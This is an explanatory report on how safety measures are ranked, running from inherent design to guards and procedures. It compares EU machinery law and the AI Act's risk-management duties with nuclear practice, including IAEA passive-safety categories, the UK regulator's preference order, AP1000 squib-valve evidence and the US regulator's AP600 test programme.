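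A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine conforms to such a standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still show that a particular machine is dangerous, but the manufacturer does not have to justify every design choice from scratch.

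The European version of ISO 12100 is a harmonised standard under the current directive. It describes a general method, so conforming to it is not enough to earn the presumption of conformity for a whole press. The manufacturer would also need to meet standards specific to presses, such as those covering guards, brakes and stopping times. In this case the credit is for following a recognised method, and a press that relies on a light curtain can also earn it.

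### The AI Act's version

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adapts the three steps for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 9(5) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information to the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

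Article 9(5) follows much the same sequence as the machinery regulation, but imposes a looser duty. The machinery regulation requires the manufacturer to eliminate hazards, and allows it to minimise risks only if that is impossible. Article 9(5) starts with risks rather than hazards, and treats eliminating and reducing them as alternatives. A provider could therefore satisfy its first item with a design that makes harm less likely but leaves the hazard in place. Article 9(5) also lacks the phrase "in the order given". Its reference to risks that cannot be eliminated implies that the provider should try elimination first, but a provider accused of skipping that step would have more room to argue than a machine manufacturer.

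The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the harmonised standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

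The same amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the French occupational safety body EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system that controls a press will then come under the machinery regulation's stricter order of safety measures, like the rest of the machine, while recruitment software will come under Article 9(5) of the AI Act.

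### General-purpose models

Neither law requires developers to design out the hazard first when a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use, and chatbots are not sold for making weapons. A separate chapter on general-purpose models requires providers of the most capable ones to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but it does not set an order for the possible measures.

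The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides some of the detail. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to appropriate mitigations that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. The chapter's list of examples starts with filtering the training data and also includes monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving users access in stages.

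The Code does not rank the examples. A developer that trained on everything and blocked dangerous answers at the output could comply as fully as one that left the dangerous material out of its training data, provided the blocking was robust enough. For open-weight models, though, the robustness requirement counts against output filters, because users can run the model without them.

Providers that sign the Code may rely on it to show that they comply, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so a developer that filters its training data has no standard it can follow to gain that presumption.

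Since 2 December 2026, the amended EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The legislators explained in the preamble that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to make such images. A provider whose system is not intended for them can comply by having reasonable and adequate safeguards, without making the system incapable of producing them. The legislators' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, output controls and abuse detection, again without a ranking.

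When judging whether the safeguards are adequate, authorities should consider foreseeable ways around them "without significant technical modification", so a provider probably isn't responsible for everything a determined user could do by retraining the model. Machinery law has a similar limit, because a company that substantially modifies a press takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The limit works reasonably well for presses, since each modified press is a heavy object with an owner. It is less reassuring for a model, because one person can remove the safeguards and send copies to thousands of others.

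### Finding the hazard in a learned system

Researchers were trying to apply inherently safe design to AI well before these laws. An early attempt came from Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, who took four categories from general safety engineering:

- Inherently safe design leaves a hazard out. An airship without hydrogen is the example.
- Safety reserves leave a margin between the expected load and the load that causes failure.
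- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can do something similar by declining to make a prediction and passing the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warnings.

For Varshney, the hazard in machine learning was that a model might pick up a quirk in its training data and then fail when conditions changed. A model for diagnosing pneumonia, for example, might learn to recognise the X-ray machine of a hospital with many pneumonia patients. Varshney proposed two inherently safe designs. One uses models simple enough to be interpreted by people, who can then spot and remove such quirks. The other leaves out any input with no causal connection to the outcome. Both may lose some accuracy on familiar data.

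Leaving out an input is the closer match to the airship, but an imperfect one. If the developer removes the hospital's name from the data, the model may still be able to infer the hospital from the contrast of the image, whereas an airship filled with helium instead of hydrogen has no hydrogen left to burn. A developer who filters out text on pathogens faces much the same problem.

The hazard Varshney addresses also differs from the one that worries developers of general-purpose models, since it comes from a model's errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, and not from accurate help with a biological weapon. Making a general-purpose model easier to interpret might help its developer find the dangerous knowledge, but would not remove it.

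Ten years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) returned to Guide 51 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They preferred it to ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk, because Guide 51 concerns harm to people, while ISO 31000 covers anything that might affect an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. They concluded that the emerging safety practices of frontier AI developers often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. Their survey sorts mitigations by whether they act on the data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem, but not by the order in which a developer should try them.

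Before choosing any safety measure, the designer of the press wrote down what the press was for and how people might misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the systems that others build around it. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

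This makes the first of the three steps hard, since a developer can't design out a hazard that nobody has identified. It also weakens the designer's last resort, which is to set narrower limits for the machine. A press that takes only steel strip is still useful, but limiting a general-purpose model to a few subjects removes its generality, which is much of what customers pay for.

### Should guards outrank changes to the model?

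In December 2024, safety researchers at the University of York published a white paper called *AI Guardrails*. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggested that the popular idea of guardrails might be too simple and that safety engineering could offer something more specific. The white paper tentatively ranks engineered controls outside a model above changes inside it. This seems to reverse the classical order, in which a designer changes the machine itself before adding guards.

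The reason is assurability, meaning how well anyone can show that a measure works. Suppose an AI model sets the dose on a hospital drug pump. Engineers can add a simple circuit that cuts off the flow above a fixed dose, analyse every way the circuit could fail, and test it thoroughly. They can't do the same for a change to the model, because training adjusts a huge number of weights at once, nobody can tell the effect by inspecting the weights, and tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. So it seems sensible to trust the circuit more.

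This is a good argument, and it shows that the classical order assumes lasting measures are also easy to check. ISO says it puts inherent measures first because they last. In machinery they are usually easy to check too, as with the 6-millimetre opening, so designers rarely have to choose between durability and ease of checking. AI developers may have to. A model that never learned virology might lack that knowledge for as long as nobody retrains it, but it is hard to prove that the knowledge is missing. The pump's circuit is much easier to verify, but a technician could disconnect it.

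The conflict with ISO 12100 is also smaller if the whole pump counts as the machine. The circuit is outside the model but inside the pump, so the pump's designer can treat it as part of the design. The European Union machinery regulation takes a similar approach to machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space. A manufacturer can meet part of this requirement by building a robot whose arm is too short to reach anyone.

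The argument is weaker for a model whose output is text. A circuit can check a dose against a limit, but no simple device can tell whether a paragraph about fermentation would help someone grow a pathogen. Developers generally use a second AI model to make that judgement, and the second model is about as opaque as the first. It may still be worth having because its task is narrower, the developer can update it quickly, and an attacker has to get past both models. These are reasons to add a layer of protection, but they don't show that the layer is easier to verify than a change to the main model.

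Assessors can also check some changes inside a model more thoroughly than others. If a developer says it filtered out documents on a certain pathogen, an assessor with access can search the training data for them. The search gives the assessor evidence besides test scores, though it can show only that the developer removed the most obvious source of the capability, not that the model lacks it. Training a model to refuse leaves no comparable evidence that the refusals will hold.

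York's ranking therefore seems right for an AI system that acts through a narrow channel, such as a pump or a robot arm, on equipment that its owner controls. It is doubtful for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, where the guard is usually another learned model. The ranking fails for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the external controls.

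## How do nuclear authorities rank inherent, passive and active safety?

The designer of a press can sometimes remove a hazard by making an opening smaller. Reactor designers have fewer such options because the reaction that produces the useful heat also fills the fuel with radioactive atoms, which keep giving off heat after the reaction stops. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6% of the reactor's full power, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries it away. Reactor safety therefore depends heavily on cooling equipment and on whether that equipment can work without outside help.

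By the late 1980s, nuclear engineers were calling new designs "passive" or "inherently safe", often without defining either term. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked specialists from reactor companies and research institutes to agree on definitions, which it published in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The group set itself a "sanity test" that its definitions must not let anyone describe the plants at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents. The IAEA later published *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* on the same subject.

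### A strict definition of inherent safety

The group took the concept from Kletz, but noted that he had never explicitly defined it. By the group's definition, a design has an inherent safety characteristic if its materials or basic concept eliminate a particular hazard, so that the hazard "can not become a safety concern in any way". No change inside or outside the plant can make the design unsafe in that respect. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire.

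By this definition, inherent safety is absolute. A plant with nothing to burn has no failure rate comparable to the one an engineer can estimate for a sprinkler system. The IAEA calls this kind of safety "deterministic", in contrast to the probabilistic safety of a sprinkler system.

A sensible reading is that events during an accident can't undo inherent safety, but a change of materials creates a different plant, which needs a new assessment. Under a literal reading, even the fireproof plant might not qualify, since someone could bring in a drum of oil.

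A nuclear power plant's inherent hazards include radioactive material and its decay heat, any surplus reactivity that could make the power surge, and the energy in hot, pressurised or chemically reactive materials. To be inherently safe, a plant would have to eliminate all of them, which the IAEA thought impossible for power reactors of a practical size. It therefore advised against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. A designer who has eliminated one hazard can still call the design inherently safe with respect to that hazard.

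The agency also advised against the term "walkaway safe", because the public might think that staff could leave the plant after an accident. It preferred to state a grace period, meaning how long a plant stays safe without human action. To calculate one, the designer must specify the accidents and the radiation dose limit, so the claim is much easier to check.

### Four categories of passive system

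Where a hazard remains, engineers have to control it with structures and equipment. The IAEA identified three things that a device or system needs in order to switch from its normal state to its safety state:

1. A signal, or a change in conditions such as a drop in pressure, has to start the action.
2. Some force or source of power has to bring about the change.
3. The system needs a means to keep working afterwards.

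A system is passive if it provides all three itself, and active if it needs outside inputs. An early draft defined "passive" as having no moving parts, but this needed awkward exceptions, such as for rupture discs, which burst at a set pressure. Some members also hesitated to count check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, as passive because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group decided to classify devices by how they work and to treat reliability separately.

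Since some systems are more self-contained than others, the group described four categories, from most to least passive:

| Category | Outside signal or power | Moving parts | Moving fluid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | No | Metal cladding that seals in the nuclear fuel |
| B | None | No | Yes | Air that circulates past the containment wall and removes heat |
| C | None | Yes | Sometimes | A pressurised water tank behind a check valve |
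| D | A signal to start, with stored energy | Yes | Usually | Control rods that fall into the reactor after a trip signal |

These categories follow from the three needs. Cladding works continuously, so it needs no signal or force to start. In category B, heat meets all three needs. The hot wall warms the air, which rises, and cooler air replaces it for as long as the wall stays hot. In category C, a pressure difference also meets all three, but it has to move a part. When the pressure in the reactor falls below the pressure in the tank, the water pushes the check valve open and flows in.

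In category D, an external signal starts the system, which supplies only the force and the means to continue. The IAEA summarises this as "passive execution/active initiation" and requires the energy that starts the system to come from a store, such as a battery or compressed gas, and not from a running generator. Any valve that starts the system must work in a single action, and the system must not depend on anyone starting it by hand.

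### Classifying an emergency cooling system

Suppose a large tank of water sits above a reactor, and the pipe from the tank to the reactor vessel has a check valve and a second valve that stays closed during normal operation. If another pipe breaks and the reactor begins to lose its cooling water, sensors detect the loss and a control circuit uses battery power to open the second valve. Gravity then carries water from the tank down to the vessel.

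The tank and the pipe belong in category A because they only have to stay intact. The water moves, so the system can't be higher than category B. The check valve has a moving flap, which lowers the system to category C. The falling water can't open the second valve, which needs sensors, a circuit and a battery. If any of these fails, the tank stays full while the reactor dries out. The whole system is therefore in category D, even though gravity moves the water.

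The system would no longer count as passive if the valve drew its power from a diesel generator or if an operator had to press a button to open it.

The designer could move the system up to category C by removing the battery-operated valve and relying on the check valve. But the check valve would then open whenever reactor pressure fell low enough, including during an ordinary shutdown. The designer might therefore reasonably keep the battery-operated valve, which opens only when the plant needs the water.

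### Passive does not mean reliable

The IAEA warned that passivity does not ensure that a system is reliable, still less that it is adequate for its task. Passive equipment avoids some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator failing to act, but it can still corrode, deform over time or break, and people can deliberately interfere with it.

A system in a higher category also isn't necessarily better than one in a lower category that does the same job. The category shows only how far the designer has applied the passive principle. Active systems can do some things better because operators can adjust them. For example, an operator can speed up or slow down a pump as an accident develops, whereas the flow from a gravity-fed tank depends mostly on the height of the water and the width of the pipe.

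An assessor can use the categories to identify which failures to look for, but not to estimate how likely they are. A category B cooler has no battery that could run flat, but the assessor still has to find out whether enough air will flow past the hot wall on a hot, windless day.

### Britain's order of preference

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ranks safety measures. Its inspectors judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. The current edition dates from 2014 and was revised in January 2020.

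ONR's first engineering principle, EKP.1, is that the basic aim for any nuclear facility should be "an inherently safe design, consistent with the ...". Such a design avoids radiological hazards instead of controlling them. Designers can get closer to this aim by holding less harmful material, keeping it in a less dangerous physical state and reducing the energy in the process. These methods are close to Kletz's strategies of minimising and moderating. The qualification about operational purposes allows a power reactor to produce the radioactive material that comes with generating power.

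ONR's example of inherent safety is a criticality-safe vessel. If enough uranium or plutonium solution collects in a compact shape, it can start a chain reaction. In a tall, narrow tank, so many neutrons escape through the sides that the reaction can't sustain itself. ONR considers inherent safety a higher standard than passive safety because the designer must show that the harm is physically impossible.

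This vessel might still fail the IAEA's stricter test. If the vessel split and the solution collected in a wide sump, the vessel's shape would no longer prevent a chain reaction. Whether a chain reaction is impossible therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the vessel, so a careful designer would also make the sump shallow.

Another principle, EKP.5, requires the designer to identify the measures that will deliver each safety function. ONR attaches an order of preference, and wants safety to depend on measures as near the top as possible:

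1. Passive measures, which need no control systems, active safety systems or human intervention.
2. Active equipment that starts automatically.
3. Active equipment that someone has to start by hand.
4. Administrative measures, such as operating procedures.
5. Mitigation, such as filters that reduce a release.

Inherent safety isn't in the list because the listed measures deal with hazards that remain in the design. ONR adds that choosing a measure near the top does not rule out others lower down. It expects several independent barriers, so that one can compensate if another fails. A plant with passive cooling may therefore also have pumps.

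ONR's glossary also defines "passive" more narrowly than the IAEA does, excluding anything that needs outside actuation or mechanical movement. Read literally, this definition excludes the cooling system with the battery-operated valve, which would count as automatically started active equipment. The two authorities could therefore agree on how a system works but disagree on whether it is passive or active.

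ONR has proposed to soften this line. In the draft of the next edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), passive measures range from fixed radiation shields to passive systems with an active start. The aim of inherent safety becomes principle KP.5, and the order of preference, which no longer includes mitigation, becomes KP.7. ONR now justifies the order by saying that it generally expects measures with more passive features to be more reliable. This is in slight tension with the IAEA's warning. It seems a fair starting assumption for a designer choosing between options, but it doesn't replace evidence about a particular system. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026.

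### As low as reasonably practicable

The order of preference is guidance for inspectors. The binding duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR calls this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator can stop adding safety measures only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

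An operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a passive cooling system would prevent harm that analysts value at £1 million over the life of a plant. If the system costs £1.5 million, the operator would probably still have to install it, even though it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If it costs £200 million because the operator must rebuild the containment to make room for a tank, the operator can refuse.

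In practice, ONR expects operators to start from established good practice, and in many cases meeting the relevant standards is enough. The principles tell inspectors what good practice looks like. Inspectors expect a new design to meet their overall intent, so a designer who chooses pumps where a passive system was feasible will need a good explanation. For an older plant, they judge case by case what improvements are still reasonable. (In February 2026 the government issued nine principles on how to apply ALARP, as ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) reported.)

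The duty is therefore more flexible than European machinery law, which makes the order of measures binding. It also applies to the plant as a whole. ONR tells its inspectors to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle, so being passive would not be enough to justify a system that made the plant more dangerous in some other way.

ONR asks for less analysis and fewer safety provisions at a facility with a low hazard. But the burden of proof is on the operator. If it can't show that a radiological hazard is absent, it has to assume one of a suitable size and justify that assumption.

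The ONR draft also gives two ways to show that a plant has "practically eliminated" accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. The operator can show that such an accident is physically impossible. Otherwise, it has to show with a high degree of confidence that the safety measures make the accident extremely unlikely. An inherent safety feature might meet the first test, but a passive system usually has to meet the second, which takes much more evidence about equipment.

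### Twelve explosive valves

The AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, shows what this evidence involves. Its emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation, but the water can't flow until certain valves open. ONR examined these valves during its Generic Design Assessment, a review of a reactor design before construction starts.

Gravity can't push water into the reactor until the pressure inside is released, because the reactor normally runs at about 155 times atmospheric pressure and a column of water 10 metres high adds only about one atmosphere. In the AP1000, four 14-inch valves release pressure at the last stage of depressurisation. Eight other valves, each 8 inches wide, open the routes from a storage tank and from the water that collects in the containment.

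All twelve are squib valves, which use a small explosive charge to open. ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) describes the mechanism. A metal cap closes the end of a pipe inside the valve. When the control system sends a current, a thin wire heats up and ignites an initiator, which ignites a larger charge. The expanding gas snaps the bolt holding up a piston, which drives down and cuts off the cap, letting water or steam through. Opening the valve this way is the active start of a category D system, since it needs an outside signal and works in a single action.

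A squib valve has no motor to jam, and its sealed cap is unlikely to leak. The idea was new to Britain's nuclear industry, however, and when the main part of the assessment ended in 2011, ONR found the evidence for the valves limited. Regulators in several countries were reviewing the valves too, and had agreed a common position the year before in MDEP's *The Design and Use of Explosive-Actuated (Squib) Valves in Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). (MDEP is the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, through which nuclear regulators share their reviews of new reactors.)

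ONR's *Squib valve concept and design substantiation* gave Westinghouse seven sets of actions. ONR asked why the company had chosen squib valves over other types, and whether the valves would work as part of the systems around them. Much of the rest concerned four problems.

One difficulty was that the operator can't test an installed squib valve by opening it, because opening it destroys the cap. The operator can open and close an ordinary valve at every inspection, but a squib valve might sit unused for years in a plant designed to last 60. Engineers have to fire other samples and infer that the installed valves will work too. To show by firing alone, with 95% confidence, that a device works at least 999 times in 1,000, they would need almost 3,000 firings without a failure. Manufacturers therefore combine smaller tests with analysis, and the regulator has to judge both.

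Westinghouse also relied partly on aerospace practice and on other organisations' tests of initiators. ONR asked why aerospace practice was relevant to a nuclear plant, and whether the tests still applied, since the AP1000 initiator had a different design and used a binder in its explosive. It also asked for results on how radiation affected the propellant, and for proof that a fire in a neighbouring area could not heat the charge enough to set it off.

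A valve might also open by accident. At full reactor pressure, this could cause the kind of coolant loss the valve was meant to control. A "safe arm device", which physically blocks the explosive train until the valve is needed, would make accidental opening less likely, but it might fail to unblock the train in an emergency. Westinghouse had left the device out, and ONR asked the company to show that this struck the right balance between the two risks. Westinghouse also had to show that the current from a technician's voltmeter would always stay below a safe limit during routine tests.

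The last problem was that identical valves can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four 14-inch valves fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in a trillion attempts. But one bad batch of explosive could disable all four, as the cost cuts at Bhopal disabled several safeguards at once. Under ONR's principles, the claimed probability of such a common-cause failure should generally be no lower than one in 100,000. ONR also asked Westinghouse to commit to replacing every cartridge from a batch if one failed its test.

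Westinghouse paused the assessment in 2011 and resumed it in 2014, having developed the design further and made and tested valves. In March 2017 ONR concluded that the company had provided adequate evidence, and closed the issue. It left six findings for any company that might later build and run the reactor. That company would have to test the actuators as built, substantiate the reliability of the explosive parts, monitor the conditions around them, and check them for ageing. It would also need a maintenance plan and a safe method for the electrical tests.

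ONR thus gave the valves credit only in the weaker sense, since the future operator would still have to show that its own valves were reliable and stayed that way. Because gravity moves the water, fewer things needed proof, and the remaining doubt was mainly about twelve small explosive charges.

### The equipment around a passive system

A more recent assessment raised similar questions about supporting equipment. Rolls-Royce SMR is developing a pressurised water reactor that would generate 470 megawatts of electricity. The company's *E3S Case Chapter 24 ALARP Summary* cites the hierarchy of controls and the use of passive, redundant and diverse systems as part of the case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

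ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Fault Studies* (2024) found no fundamental shortfall that could prevent construction, but identified two possible weaknesses in the balance of the design. One concerned the safety class the company had given to equipment supporting its passive system for removing decay heat. The class sets the standards for building and maintaining the equipment. Under ONR's principles, supporting services generally count as part of the system they support, so a passive cooler might depend on a part built to a lower standard than the cooler itself.

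The other weakness was that some separate safety measures shared components. If a passive system and its backup rely on the same valve, a single fault could disable both. ONR carried these questions forward to the next stage. It also noted that the company's test rigs would not produce data in time for the design assessment, so at this stage the inspector could assess only the company's plan for validating its computer models.

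## What tests did the US regulator require before it credited passive reactors?

Britain's regulator judges the evidence for a new safety feature against general principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a specific rule on such evidence, which applies to passive designs, among others. A designer who replaces pumps with gravity must therefore prove more than one who uses pumps that have run for decades in other plants.

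The rule covers any design that differs significantly from earlier water-cooled reactors or uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to keep the reactor safe. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004), also known as NUREG-1793, sets out three demands:

1. The designer must show that each safety feature performs, through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these.
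2. The designer must show by the same means that the effects of the features on one another are acceptable.
3. There must be enough data on the features to check the computer codes used in the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents.

These requirements were then in Part 52 of the NRC's regulations and are now in section 50.43(e) of Part 50. The current text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also allows acceptable testing of a prototype plant over a similar range of conditions instead. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a prototype as a nuclear plant used to test new safety features. A designer who chose this route would need someone to pay for a reactor before there was a certified design to sell.

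The third demand shaped the tests most. Nobody can put a full-size reactor through every accident, so safety analysis relies on computer codes that predict pressures, temperatures and water levels. The tests mainly show whether those predictions can be trusted.

"Sufficient" is not defined numerically, which leaves a lot to the NRC's judgement. The agency's policy encourages inherent and passive features, but Viktorov (2011) points out in *Projecting Regulatory Expectations for Advanced Reactor Designs* that it also makes applicants responsible for testing whatever is new. The Part 53 rules for advanced reactors similarly require the designer to demonstrate each feature and consider interdependent effects throughout the plant (eCFR, *Design requirements*).

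### How gravity cools the core

The AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor from Westinghouse, was the first passive water-cooled design the NRC reviewed. Westinghouse applied for certification in June 1992, and NRC staff finished the review in September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Final Rule*). The later AP1000, whose explosive valves ONR spent years examining, has the same layout with larger parts.

Suppose a small pipe breaks and the reactor starts to lose water. In an older plant, pumps would force in more. In the AP600, several things happen instead:

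1. Valves open below two core makeup tanks full of cold water. A pipe from the reactor to the top of each tank keeps the two at the same pressure. Cold water is denser than hot water, so it sinks into the reactor while hot water rises to take its place. Water also circulates through a heat exchanger in a large storage tank, which absorbs heat from the core.
2. When either makeup tank is down to 67.5% full, the first of four stages of relief valves opens. The next two follow on timers, and the fourth opens when a tank is down to 20%.
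3. Once the reactor's pressure falls below about 48 atmospheres, compressed nitrogen pushes water in from two more tanks.
4. When the pressure is within about one atmosphere of the pressure in the surrounding containment building, water can drain from the storage tank by gravity.
5. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and runs back down for reuse. Outside the steel, rising air carries the heat away, helped by water that trickles from a tank on the roof and evaporates.

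According to *AP1000* (Gaio, Westinghouse, 2008), American utilities expected a passive plant to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident without operator action, compared with 30 minutes for an updated conventional plant.

The weak point of passive cooling is that the forces driving the water are small. If engineers underestimate the resistance of the pipes by half an atmosphere, the error uses up 5% of the pressure from a pump that supplies ten atmospheres, but half the pressure from a tank of water that supplies one. A pocket of steam in the wrong pipe could matter just as much.

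The systems also affect one another. The makeup tanks and the heat exchanger cool the reactor, which changes its pressure. The pressure affects how fast the tanks drain, and that determines when the relief valves open. Operators could upset this sequence by starting an ordinary pump to help. NRC staff concluded that passive systems might be simpler in concept but were potentially more susceptible to such interactions, and that the industry had very little experience with most of them. Existing data came largely from plants with pumps and, according to the record of an NRC meeting on test plans, were insufficient for the behaviour expected in the AP600.

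### Testing one component at a time

Westinghouse first tested the main components separately. It built a model of the core makeup tank in Pennsylvania, at half the real tank's height and about an eighth of its diameter. Engineers injected steam, drained the tank at different pressures and measured how the hot and cold water formed layers. The tests ran from May 1993 to September 1994, and the NRC accepted the data for checking the codes.

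An Italian laboratory at Casaccia built the pipework for the first three stages of relief valves at full size. This avoided most questions about scale, although each stage had only one real valve and a restriction in the pipe in place of the second. Westinghouse did not test the fourth stage separately, saying that it had sized those valves conservatively and would test them as part of the whole system. This decision caused problems with the AP1000.

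Before the NRC's review of the test programme began, Westinghouse had tested the heat exchanger with three straight tubes, but the real one has several hundred C-shaped tubes. Violent boiling around a full bundle might surround the tubes with steam and sharply reduce the heat they could shed. At a meeting in early 1996, NRC staff favoured more tests, possibly during the start-up of the first plant, while Westinghouse preferred to rely on a pessimistic calculation (NRC, 1996).

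The NRC and Westinghouse settled the matter with a blind prediction. The NRC had its own data from a test in Japan with C-shaped tubes. It gave Westinghouse the temperature and flow of the water entering the tubes and the temperatures in the surrounding tank, and asked it to predict the temperatures along the tubes and at the outlet. The predictions came within a few degrees of the measurements. This is better evidence than a close fit to data Westinghouse had already seen, because the company couldn't adjust its model to match the measurements.

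The containment needed tests too. Wind might work against the rising air that cools the steel, so engineers put scale models of the plant in wind tunnels, along with models of nearby hills and cooling towers. They also ran water over a full-size section of the dome to see how evenly it spread, and heated a one-eighth-scale steel vessel with steam. In that vessel, evaporation accounted for about 75% of the heat removed from the outside. But the NRC and Westinghouse agreed that the vessel was correctly scaled only for steady conditions, so they could not use it to predict how the containment would respond minute by minute in an accident.

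### Three models of the whole system

Component tests could not meet the rule's second requirement, which concerned how features affect one another. Engineers tested these interactions in three integral test facilities, which joined models of the components into one system and used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

| Facility | Height compared with the AP600 | Highest pressure | Volume compared with the AP600 | Main use |
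|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Piacenza, Italy | Full | Full | 1/395 | The early, high-pressure part of an accident |
| APEX, Oregon State University | One quarter | About 27 atmospheres | 1/192 | The later, low-pressure part and long-term cooling |
| ROSA, Tokai, Japan | Full | Full | About 1/30 | The NRC's own confirmatory tests |

Height matters because the weight of a column of water depends on it, and pressure matters because it changes how water boils. A facility that keeps both at full scale has to be very thin to be affordable. SPES-2 had 1/395 of the AP600's volume at the same height, so its vessels and pipes were roughly a twentieth as wide, with about twenty times as much metal surface for each litre of water. Early in a test, too much heat leaked out through the metal, so the engineers turned up the heaters. Later, the hot metal returned heat to the water and made too much steam,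 so they fitted oversized vents.

The accidents simulated in SPES-2 included broken pipes, burst steam generator tubes and a broken steam line, and the core never overheated. In the small-break tests that used only the passive systems, the facility depressurised fully and water from the storage tank kept the core covered. The main surprise was that pressures and flows sometimes oscillated. Westinghouse attributed this to changes in water density that stopped once the steam generators had drained, well before the core could be uncovered. The NRC accepted the explanation.

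The APEX tests continued further into the accident, to the stage where water collects at the bottom of the containment and flows back into the reactor. They also produced oscillations. The NRC judged that some came from the facility's reduced height, and that others could occur in a real plant but would stop while there was still a large margin of water above the core. Someone had also installed a check valve incorrectly, and in one test, water escaped through a simulated one-inch break at roughly the rate expected from a two-inch break. Nobody found the cause, but the NRC still used the result because instruments downstream had measured the actual flow.

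The third facility, ROSA, gave the NRC evidence that did not come from the applicant. ROSA was a Japanese model of a conventional reactor. Under an agreement with the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, the NRC paid to modify it to represent the AP600 (*ROSA/AP600 testing*). *ROSA AP600 Testing* (Kukita et al., 1996) gives the modified facility's volume as 1/30.5 of the AP600's, which makes it by far the largest of the three.

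Certification did not require these tests, according to an NRC comparison of the facilities, but they gave the agency an additional technical basis for its decision. Some of the accidents tested were worse than those the plant must be designed to withstand. *NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing in the ROSA/AP600 test facility* reports that the safety systems appeared to perform as designed, with no danger of the core heating up in the scenarios investigated and no harmful interactions between systems.

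ROSA wasn't an exact copy of the AP600 either. An earlier study, *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility*, found that the facility could reproduce most of the expected behaviour, but would less accurately reproduce slow accidents and accidents that affected the reactor's two sides differently.

### How engineers decide that a small model is good enough

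Before engineers can use a water level measured in a model to predict the level in a plant 395 times larger, they have to show that the same processes dominate in both. They do this through scaling analysis, in which they write equations for the flow of mass, momentum and energy and arrange them so that the important quantities become ratios without units. If a ratio has a similar value in the model and the plant, the process it describes should play a similar part in both.

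Suppose the core of a plant makes enough steam to fill the reactor's steam space in 100 seconds. A model has 1/200 of the volume, but its heaters make steam at 1/250 of the plant's rate. Dividing the relative steam rate by the relative volume gives

(1/250) ÷ (1/200) = 0.8.

The model fills with steam at 0.8 times the speed of the plant, taking 125 seconds instead of 100. According to NRC's *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002), Westinghouse treated a model as adequately scaled for a process if this ratio was between 0.5 and 2, so this model would pass.

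The range is wide enough to let a process run twice as fast in the model as in the plant. It applies separately to each process and each phase of an accident, so a facility can be suitable for some phases and not others. When Westinghouse compared the facilities with the AP1000, SPES-2 scored 0.77 for steam production during the first stages of depressurisation. APEX scored 5.58 for steam venting in the same phase, far outside the range, but 1.24 for an important ratio in the later phase, when water drains in by gravity.

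No single list of ratios is correct. Westinghouse used about 40 in its basic analysis of the AP600 and added others to check for interactions and local effects. One national laboratory that advised the NRC used 38, and another used 127.

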